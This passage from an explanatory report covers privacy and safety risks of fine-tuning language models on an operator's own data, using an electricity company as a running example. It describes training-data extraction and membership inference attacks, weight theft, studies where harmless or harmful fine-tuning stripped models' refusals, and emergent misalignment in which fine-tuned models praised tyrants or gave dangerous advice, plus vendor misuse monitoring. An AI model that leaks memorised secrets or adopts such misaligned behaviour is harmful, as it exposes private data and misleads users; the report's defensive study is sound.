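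If the company trains the model itself, the note stays on its own machines, but more of its employees may see it. A note that only the maintenance department could open is now in a file that data engineers work with, and perhaps on a poorly guarded test server. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn against exposing live data in test environments. In their generator example, the company has to protect the collected data in transit and in storage, and log every access or change.

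| Where the note could leak | Vendor's fine-tuning service | Company's own training |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance system that holds the original | Company's staff | Company's staff |
| Transfer | Anyone who can intercept and decrypt the upload | Anyone who can intercept copies on the company's network |
| Stored training file | Company's staff who prepared it, and vendor's staff | Company's engineers |
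| Customised weights | Vendor's staff | Company's engineers, and anyone to whom they give a copy |
| Running model | Anyone who can query it, and the vendor if it keeps logs | Anyone who can query it |

The vendor's route mostly adds places where the note could leak, because the original stays in the maintenance system. But the vendor may guard those places much better than the company guards its test server. The last row is nearly the same for both routes, because if the company lets outside contractors query the finished model, one of them might get the note out of it.

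### Why models store private details

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its loss on the token $x_i$ is

$$\ell_i=-\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose the contractor's number has ten random digits and each digit is one token. A model that has never seen the number can do no better than give each digit a probability of 1/10, so its total loss on the number is 10 × ln 10, or about 23. The model can reduce that loss only by storing the number, because general knowledge of repair notes doesn't help it predict random digits. Training therefore pushes the model to memorise the details it couldn't have worked out, and these are often private.

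An attacker can exploit memorisation in two ways. Extraction means getting the model to produce a record that the attacker doesn't have. Membership inference means working out whether a record that the attacker already has was in the training set. For the phone number, only extraction matters much. But a saboteur who has bought a note about generator 4 that might be forged could use membership inference to check whether it is genuine. And if a clinic trains a model on the records of patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

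### How often extraction works

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how often a secret has to appear in training data before someone can extract it. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned four small models on the combined data. Some secrets appeared once and others up to 50 times. The simulated attacker could only query the models, but knew the text that came just before each secret.

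The attacker hardly ever recovered a secret that appeared once. With Llama 3.2, which has about 1 billion weights, the success rate was 16.4% for secrets that appeared 5 times, 64.4% for 10 times and 94.7% for 20 times. With Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size, it was close to zero up to 10 appearances, then 7.7% at 20 and 61.7% at 50. An operator therefore can't read off a safe number of repetitions from someone else's model. (Each model went through the data three times, so it processed a secret with 10 appearances 30 times.)

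Different secrets appeared at each frequency, so the groups might have differed in some other way. To check this, Noor and colleagues trained a 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model on the same 50 secrets at each of five frequencies. The extraction rate rose from 0% at one appearance to 36% at 5, 90% at 10 and 98% at 50.

The contractor's number could easily appear in 20 notes. Deleting duplicates wouldn't help, because each note describes a different repair. But the planted secrets always followed the same words, while her number would follow different ones, so the rates above may not apply to it. The company can keep her number out of the model by replacing all phone numbers with a placeholder before training, since the model doesn't need them to recognise a fault. It can't do the same with the cracked bearing, because it wants the model to learn about faults.

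Larger models memorise more of the data they are fine-tuned on. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight passes. They then gave each model 12 to 20 tokens from an example and checked whether it reproduced the next 20 exactly. A model with 2.8 billion weights did so for 12.2% of the examples, a 12-billion-weight model from the same family for 21.8%, and a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model for 25.7%. The researchers hadn't planted any repeated secrets in the data. Some of the memorised text was probably stock phrases, which are common in the news articles they used and reveal little.

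Extra passes through the data increase memorisation, much as extra copies do. In *Fragments to Facts* (2025), a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights reproduced more of its fine-tuning data after ten passes than after one. Slack and Al Moubayed found that memorisation rises steeply in the first few passes, often before the model reaches its best score on the task. Stopping training at that score is therefore often too late to prevent much of the memorisation.

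Slack and Al Moubayed tried stopping training earlier, as soon as the model's output overlapped too much with the training text. This cut average memorisation from about 18% to 8.3%, but left task scores 7.8 points below the best. Penalising the model during training for being too confident about short phrases worked better, cutting memorisation to 5.5% and lowering scores by 5 points. Slack and Al Moubayed describe these drops in score as small, but they might matter to an operator fine-tuning to gain a few points of accuracy.

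These results apply less to the failure predictor, which returns a single probability and so can't be made to output a sensor log. But if someone already has a week of readings, an unusually confident answer might still reveal that the company trained on them.

### Membership inference on fine-tuned models

The usual method compares the customised model with its base model. If fine-tuning has reduced the loss on a note by an unusual amount, the note was probably in the training set. But fine-tuning on repair notes makes the model better at predicting words like "bearing" in any repair note. A few such words can account for most of the average reduction in loss, whether or not this particular note was in the training set.

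Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by counting instead of averaging. Their attack slides a window of w tokens along a text of n tokens and computes

$$T(w)=\frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1}\mathbf 1\!\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\ell_j^{\text{base}}>\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\ell_j^{\text{custom}}\right]$$

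This is the share of windows in which the customised model does better than the base model. A single technical term can now change the result only in the few windows that contain it, however large its effect. The attack repeats the count with several window sizes and averages the results.

Across eleven datasets, the attack scored 0.839 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged 1% of texts from outside the training set, it correctly flagged 14.6% of those inside. A saboteur who tested 1,000 genuine notes and 1,000 forgeries would flag about 146 of the genuine notes and 10 of the forgeries, so he would miss most of the genuine notes but could be fairly sure that a flagged note was genuine.

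The attacker needs the model's loss on every token. Anyone with the weights can calculate it, and some popular server software will return it on request. A company that hosts its own model can turn that feature off so that users see only text.

The company can't tell from a successful membership attack which notes someone could extract. Noor and colleagues tested whether membership scores could separate the secrets they had extracted from the ones they hadn't. The window-based method scored 0.544, barely better than guessing, and the loss alone scored 0.691. The company therefore can't use these scores to find its riskiest notes and remove only those.

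### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

In differential privacy, ε limits how much one example can change the odds of any given training result, and δ is a small probability that this limit fails. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) calls the method the gold standard for protecting fine-tuning data, but tests how well it works in practice.

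Suppose a saboteur thinks there is a 50% chance that the note about generator 4 was in the training set. If δ is small enough to ignore, nothing he learns from the model can raise that estimate above $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

| ε | Highest certainty the saboteur can reach |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

The guarantee is therefore strong when ε is 0.1 and very weak when it is 8, yet much of the work on language models uses values between 3 and 8. The guarantee also applies to only one example at a time. If the contractor's number appears in 50 notes and ε is 5, the limit for all 50 together is 50 × 5 = 250, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection.

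To train this way, an engineer computes the gradient $g_i$ for each example in a batch of size B, shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C, and adds random noise before updating the weights:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

The limit stops any single example from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains. Noor and colleagues tried the limit without the noise and got mixed results. With Llama 3.2, it cut extraction of secrets that appeared 20 times from 94.7% to 38.7%, but the attacker recovered every secret that appeared 50 times. With Gemma 3, extraction of secrets that appeared 50 times rose from 61.7% to 83.3%.

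With noise at ε = 5, they made 9,600 attempts across the four models and extracted no secrets, even those that appeared 50 times. Ten further random attempts on each secret also failed. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results, which show only that these particular attacks failed, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

Marek and colleagues used a stronger membership attack and were less reassured. They assumed an attacker who has similar text and trains an imitation of the customised model for comparison. On text unlike the base model's own training data, the attack's average score was 0.98 without differential privacy, 0.73 at ε = 8 and 0.61 at ε = 0.1. The attack scored slightly higher on text similar to the base model's training data. They conclude that operators need an ε below about 0.1.

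That conclusion seems too strong. The ceiling in the table also applies to this kind of score, so at ε = 0.1 the score should be at most about 0.525. Some of the measured 0.61 must come from something else, perhaps chance differences between the texts inside and outside the training set. The same may be true of the 0.73. An attacker who had only the base model for comparison scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on average at ε = 8. The electricity company should worry more about someone with a large collection of similar repair notes, such as another electricity company or a vendor that serves several.

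Privacy of this kind costs accuracy. Noor and colleagues tested their models on three tasks, with and without differential privacy at ε = 5:

| Model | Sorting news by topic | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Finding personal details in a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 89.9% → 77.8% | 78.8% → 47.4% | 98.9% → 78.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 90.1% → 83.3% | 86.5% → 73.8% | 99.3% → 82.8% |
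| Gemma 3 | 89.6% → 74.7% | 74.6% → 58.0% | 96.7% → 74.5% |
| VaultGemma | 88.7% → 47.8% | 54.1% → 32.4% | 96.5% → 63.4% |

The last column combines how many details the model found with how many it got right. The second task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma ended up no better than guessing. Google had also trained that model's base weights with differential privacy, but this evidently didn't reduce the performance lost in private fine-tuning.

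A specialist could probably get better results from training with noise than Noor and colleagues did, because they kept the learning rate and the batch size of 64 the same with and without noise to make the comparison fair. Noisy training usually works better with much larger batches, because the noise is then smaller relative to the sum of the gradients. Even so, a company that needs its model to distinguish a cracked bearing from routine wear might reasonably prefer to remove the phone numbers, restrict who can query the model and train without noise.

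### When the weights leave the company

Suppose the company trains the model in-house and then sends a copy to the firm that services its generators. The copy contains everything the model has memorised, including the note about generator 4. The service firm can also do more with the weights than with a chat window. It can calculate the loss on any text and try millions of prompts without appearing in the company's logs, and the company has no way to take the copy back.

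The copy may also be very small. When Marek and colleagues used LoRA on a model with 1 billion weights, they trained only about 1 million additional ones. At two bytes each, these come to about 2 megabytes, small enough to email. If the base model is public, the recipient can download the rest.

Since nobody can predict which note the model will reveal, the company should restrict access to the weights as tightly as access to the most sensitive note in the training data. If 9,999 notes are routine and one describes how to get past the control room locks, only people allowed to read that one should be able to query the model. That restriction defeats much of the purpose of a model meant to help every engineer.

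Intelligence agencies have an extreme version of this problem. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives the example of an Iraq analyst who shouldn't read reports from secret sources in China, but could ask her AI assistant for the sources' names if it had trained on those reports. German (2026) warns in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that the right prompt could reveal any confidential file a model has trained on. The measurements support a slightly weaker claim, because Noor and colleagues almost never recovered a secret that appeared only once. But an agency can't risk a leak to find out which of its files are the exceptions.

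An organisation could train a separate model for each group of people with the same access, but five restricted categories could require up to 31 models, one for each combination that someone might have permission to read. Raymond's company and others sell an alternative that keeps the records out of training and stores them in a searchable library. When someone asks a question, the software finds relevant records that this person is allowed to read and passes them to the model along with the question. Five categories then need only five libraries. Deleting a record from the library also removes it from the system, whereas deleting a training file leaves the trained model unchanged.

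This would suit the electricity company if its engineers mainly want to find old notes. But the model still has to read each note to answer, so whoever hosts it could see and log the contents. The failure predictor can't work by looking things up, because it has to learn a pattern from years of readings.

### Whether the weights are personal data

The contractor's phone number is personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. If the company operates in the EU, it needs to know whether the weights of a model trained on her number also count as personal data.

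In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, rejects the idea that a trained model is always anonymous and leaves national authorities to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions cover all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

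The organisation responsible for the data has to provide evidence of this, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, by the law firm CMS, adds that the assessment should allow for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. The company therefore can't rely entirely on limiting queries to its own engineers.

A model that reveals 64% of the phone numbers that appeared 10 times in its training data, as Llama 3.2 did, would surely fail. The company would have a much better case with a model trained with differential privacy that revealed none in 9,600 attempts, though a regulator could still ask about attacks that nobody tried. It would have an easier argument than in either case if it removed the numbers before training, along with names and other identifying details.

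These tests don't depend on who did the training. If the weights fail them, a vendor that has deleted the company's training file but kept the customised model still holds the contractor's personal data. The GDPR doesn't protect the information about the cracked bearing, because it isn't about a person, so the company has to protect it through contracts and security.

### Stolen weights

A thief who steals a model's weights gets the model and whatever it has memorised. A report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines how developers of leading AI models could prevent such theft. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The attackers it considers range from opportunistic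 criminals to state operations with enormous resources.

*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains three of the levels. A developer at level 1 can defend itself only against amateurs, one at level 3 against organised cybercriminals and its own staff, and one at level 5 against a state that has made it a priority target. The speaker says some AI laboratories still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though he expects them to move the weights entirely into data centres.

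Each extra copy of a model gives a thief another chance to steal it. If a company keeps copies on a training machine, a test server, a live server, a backup and a laptop, and each has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 4.9%. In practice the laptop probably accounts for most of the risk, so the company would gain more by deleting that copy than by improving security at its data centre.

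A vendor can keep far fewer copies per customer and hire better security staff. But a store that holds the customised models of 500 companies is worth much more to a thief than any one of those models, so it attracts attackers who wouldn't target a single model that reads repair notes. A vendor at level 3 that faces a determined state could be less safe than a small manufacturer at level 1 that no attacker has noticed. The electricity company can't count on going unnoticed, because states have reasons to attack power stations. It might well be safer with the vendor, as long as the vendor's defences are strong enough to stop the attackers its store attracts.

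Thieves would also have different reasons for stealing each kind of model. A competitor or a foreign government could use a vendor's secret base model immediately. An open-weight model is already free to download, so a thief would steal a company's fine-tuned version mainly for what it reveals about the company. The highest levels of security would therefore be excessive for many customised models, and removing sensitive details before training makes the weights less attractive to steal.

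Guarding the weights does not stop people from sharing what they remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts weights, which are a single digital object, with a developer's research ideas, which people can pass on in a brief conversation. People can pass on operational secrets in the same way. A vendor engineer who has read the note about generator 4 will still know about the crack after the vendor deletes every file.

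## How customer training changes safety behaviour, and who is responsible

Fine-tuning a language model on repair notes can make it more willing to help with dangerous requests, even if the notes contain nothing harmful. Someone therefore has to check whether the fine-tuned model still refuses the requests it refused before.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it answer more harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. When they sent each model 330 harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers had risen from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Openly harmful data did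 far more damage. Ten such examples, which cost less than $0.20 to train on, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

Both models are long out of date, but newer ones can have the same weakness. Training on harmless mathematics data also weakened the refusals of the clean Llama 3.2 model that Gloaguen and colleagues used for comparison.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers one explanation. It found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. A model that begins with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse, while one that begins with "Sure" usually goes on to help. Alpaca's answers nearly always start by doing what the user asked, so training on them makes such an opening more likely for every request. The company's repair notes could have the same effect if its engineers turn them into questions with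 direct answers.

The engineers who use the repair-note reader have little reason to ask it for anything harmful, so weaker refusals might not matter much to the company. They would matter more if the company used the same model in a public chatbot.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that are absent from the fine-tuning data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising tyrants or suggesting dangerous uses for old medicines. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same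 questions.

The effect was weaker in the open-weight models tested, and the rate for GPT-4o was lower on a broader set of questions. But the effect seems to grow with model capability. In the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached about 50% for GPT-4.1.

Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, as did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The flaws alone therefore don't cause the change. A plausible explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would quietly give people flawed code, and then behaves like that assistant in other tasks.

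The misaligned GPT-4o still refused most openly harmful requests, so an operator that tested only refusals could have missed the problem. To find it, the operator would also have to ask enough open-ended questions. If a model gives a misaligned answer 20% of the time, 20 questions have about a 99% chance of producing at least one. If it does so 0.5% of the time, the operator needs about 920 questions for a 99% chance.

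Researchers at OpenAI got similar results by training models on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance instead of flawed code (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). A model trained on bad advice about cars might suggest robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues used data such as bad medical advice to produce the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion weights, which an operator could run on its own machines.

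The electricity company's project is worryingly similar to car maintenance. Old repair notes may record unsafe shortcuts, such as bypassing a vibration alarm to keep a generator running through a cold week. If the engineers turn those notes into recommended answers, they are training the model to give dangerous advice. A handful of bad notes among 10,000 probably wouldn't change the model's overall behaviour, since Wang and colleagues found that correct examples dilute the effect. But the model could still repeat the shortcuts, which is reason enough to remove them from the training data.

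### Preventing and repairing the damage

Emergent misalignment is fairly easy to reverse once someone notices it. Wang and colleagues restored normal behaviour in misaligned models by fine-tuning them on a few hundred good examples. They also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that was strongest when they processed text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned one behave better.

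That repair doesn't solve the earlier problem, because Alpaca's answers were also good examples, and training on them weakened refusals. An operator that wants both good advice and intact refusals has to train on examples of both. Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the customer's data, which helped, but the models remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

Another approach is to penalise the model during training for drifting away from the original. In a typical version, the trainer minimises

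$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the customer's examples. The second measures how far the new model's probabilities for each next token differ from the base model's, and β sets the weight of this second term. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested such a penalty, among other methods intended for fine-tuning services, in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. The penalty can reduce misalignment, but it also hinders learning when the customer's task requires the model to answer differently from the base model. A company that wants its model to use the company's own fault codes would have to set β low enough for the model to learn them.

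In inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues proposed in 2025, the trainer adds an instruction to each bad example that asks for the bad behaviour, and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Training is then less likely to change the model's general character, because the instruction already accounts for the bad answer. This resembles the harmless result with the security class. The method works best if the trainer knows what is wrong with the data, but a company that knew which notes were dangerous could delete them instead.

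A developer can also make some abilities hard to add through later training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of a model's base training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on that subject, far more than models with ordinary safeguards. Filtering is promising for open-weight models, whose developers can't check how they are used later. But it protects only against harms that depend on the missing knowledge, so a filtered model can still learn to give bad advice about bearings.

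### What a vendor can check and what an operator can check

A vendor that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the customer's examples before training and test the finished model before releasing it. OpenAI did both in the service it is now winding down. A vendor can also compare thousands of customised models and learn which kinds of data cause problems. People can evade data screening, so a vendor that screens the data but doesn't test the finished model would miss some bad models.

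Operators that hold the weights can skip these checks, and some will, because they are in a hurry or want a model without refusals. Nobody can force a company that has downloaded an open-weight model to run the checks.

But a careful operator can be stricter than any vendor. The electricity company knows which advice would wreck a generator, and a vendor's general tests are unlikely to cover it. The company's engineers can write 300 requests for dangerous repairs, run them through both the base model and the customised one, and refuse to install the new version if it does worse. If the customised model gets all 300 right, they can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on requests of that kind is below 1%. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by researchers working with Anthropic, describes another check, which uses a model's internal activity to flag training examples likely to push it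 towards unwanted traits. An operator can run this check itself if the model is open-weight, but otherwise needs the vendor to do it.

The vendor's tests therefore provide a minimum of testing for careless customers, but they are a poor substitute for the tests a careful customer would run. Neither side can test everything people will later ask, so vendors also want to monitor their models in use.

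### Anthropic's 30-day logs

Large business customers had come to expect zero data retention, an arrangement in which the vendor discards prompts and answers after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended this arrangement for its strongest models, the Mythos class, which includes Fable. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires every prompt and answer to be stored for 30 days, whichever platform the customer uses. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the logs stay with the cloud provider.

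By default, nobody at Anthropic can read conversations. If automated software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

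Anthropic argues that some attacks look harmless one request at a time. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, or spread a break-in over several accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves have used credentials stolen from business customers, and that this misuse is hard to spot without a record of normal traffic. This is a good reason to keep logs for some period, but it doesn't establish how long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never claimed to need exactly 30 days.

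Anthropic predicted in a risk report that its data-logging rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. An adviser to companies told Forlini that many of them had an "almost allergic reaction". Banks and other regulated firms often accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models, because adding a new holder of sensitive data meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because its secret questions would have ended up in the logs.

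Customers who objected could still use the latest version of Anthropic's Opus model, which the company exempted, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's alternatives

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's software looks for patterns across them. OpenAI also planned a version in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

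Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of such a pattern. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in another they ask about remote access and which security tools might notice it. When the detection software finds a pattern like this, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation if they want to appeal. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception. US law requires OpenAI to report them, so it keeps them for staff to review.

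OpenAI's developer documentation, as of late November, says it can make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers after written notice. In one variant, OpenAI stores their content in encrypted logs that its staff can't review unless the law requires it. In the other, which is only for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read content that OpenAI's software has flagged.

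Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, and let eligible customers use Fable without retention until the new system was ready. The public beta opened on 23 November. Customers still have to keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but in their own cloud accounts and under their own encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If a scan finds something, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't open the conversation.

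| Scheme | What it stores, and where | Who or what can read the content | What the vendor learns from an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule of June 2026 | Prompts and answers for 30 days, with Anthropic or the cloud provider | Automated software, and approved Anthropic reviewers after a flag | The flagged conversation |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Prompts and answers, on the customer's infrastructure | Automated software and the customer | Type and severity of the activity |
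| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Prompts and answers for 30 days, in the customer's cloud account | Automated software; reports differ about the customer's staff | That an alert exists, with some metadata |

The reports differ on how much of a flagged conversation the customer can read. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, writes that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) cites documentation that describes the stored records as encrypted in a form the customer's staff can't read directly. Both could be right if the team looks up the conversation in its own logs. The alert contains no prompts or answers, only details such as the category of harm and the transcript number. A customer without its own logs might therefore be unable to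 find out what was said when it investigates an alert.

On Anthropic's own platform, the beta also doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The customer then has to trust Amazon or Google instead of Anthropic.

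Both schemes keep the content from the vendor's employees, but the vendor's software still has to decrypt and read it, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out. The paper noted before either rollout that neither company had published an independent audit. It also raises the question of whether a court could order disclosure of logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the vendor. An intruder who took control of the monitoring software might also be able to read the content.

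OpenAI is working on a partial answer. According to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), it began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and by late November was testing a second system, Private Inference, with a closed group. Private Inference uses confidential computing, running the model in hardware that shields data from the machine's owner, so that OpenAI couldn't see prompts even while its model was answering them.

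### Keeping prompts is different from training on them

People often confuse these two complaints. A vendor can delete a stored prompt completely, but not what a model has memorised from it.

Anthropic's June rule changed only data retention. Anthropic still promises not to train on business customers' data, and it says data under the new safeguards won't train its misuse detectors either. But customers had sensible reasons to object, because an intruder can steal stored prompts and a court can demand them. Last year a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, and OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never held their data.

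None of this gives an operator a way to train privately on a vendor's machines. According to its documentation, OpenAI does not offer zero retention for fine-tuning jobs, and it stores the training files until the customer deletes them. So a company could have all its questions about repair notes processed without retention while the 10,000 notes it uploaded for training stayed on OpenAI's servers.

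If the company runs its own model, it avoids the dispute but has to do the monitoring itself. It can notice an employee's odd requests, or the use of a stolen password, only if it keeps logs and someone reads them. It also lacks the vendor's experience of attacks on other customers.

### Who answers under European law

The EU's AI Act places most duties on the provider, roughly the party that develops a system or model and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. An operator can become the provider of a system that it bought. Article 25 sets out three ways in which this happens with high-risk systems, the category with the heaviest duties:

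- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk

The original provider then stops being responsible for that system. It still has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

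The failure predictor may well be high-risk, because the category includes safety components in the supply of electricity. If it only helps to schedule maintenance, the company can argue that it isn't a safety component. That is much harder to argue if the company relies on it to protect people near the generator. A company that built the predictor for its own use would be its provider from the start, so Article 25 wouldn't be needed to make it one.

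If the company buys a high-risk predictor and retrains it on new sensor readings, whether that counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what the vendor planned. A modification is substantial if the vendor didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Yearly retraining that the vendor described and assessed in advance normally wouldn't count, but retraining the predictor for a different type of turbine might.

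The repair-note reader isn't high-risk as planned, but it would be if a manager used it to rate the engineers by the quality of their notes. Systems that evaluate workers' performance are on the high-risk list, so the company would become the provider of a high-risk system even if it hadn't changed the model's weights.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for systems on that list to 2 December 2027.

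Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the base model under the repair-note reader. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission explained when someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider of it. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. The usual estimate of training compute is

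$$C\approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens processed. Take a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens:

$$C_{\text{base}}\approx 6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=6.3\times10^{24}$$

One third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning all the weights on 1 billion tokens takes about

$$C_{\text{fine-tune}}\approx 6\times(7\times10^{10})\times10^{9}=4.2\times10^{20}$$

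which falls short of the threshold by a factor of 5,000. The company's project is smaller still. If its 10,000 notes average 500 tokens and the model goes through them three times, it processes 15 million tokens and falls short by a factor of more than 300,000.

Some developers don't reveal how much computing power they used. If the company couldn't be expected to know or estimate the figure, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models. Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens would still fall short of that third by a factor of about 80.

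The Commission had a reasonable aim, since thousands of small companies fine-tune models and few could produce a model developer's paperwork. Even a modifier above the threshold has to document only its own changes. But the computing power used for fine-tuning is a poor measure of its effect on safety. Ten examples were enough to remove most of the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 6,000 made GPT-4o praise tyrants. An operator can greatly change a model's behaviour without taking on any of a model provider's duties. It also seems unfair to hold the original developer responsible for behaviour that someone else trained into the model.

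Contracts and ordinary liability law have to fill most of that gap. The EU's new product liability rules cover software that reaches the market or enters use after 9 December 2026. They treat anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as its manufacturer. If a contractor is injured working on a cracked bearing that the company's customised model classed as safe, she may be able to claim against the company as the model's manufacturer. The company couldn't use the same rules to recover the cost of a wrecked generator from the base model's developer, because they exclude damage to property used only for business.

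## Whether local training gives more accurate models that are harder to attack

People who favour local training say that the resulting model fits the operator's site better because it learned from the operator's own data, and that it is harder for attackers to fool because nobody else has a copy. A model could fit its site well and still be easy to fool, so each claim needs its own evidence. The best evidence on accuracy comes from hospitals.

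### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and the first version used the same coefficients in all of them.

Epic and its critics measure such models by the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick at random one patient who goes on to develop sepsis and one who doesn't. The AUC is the chance that the model gives the first patient the higher score, with ties counting as half:

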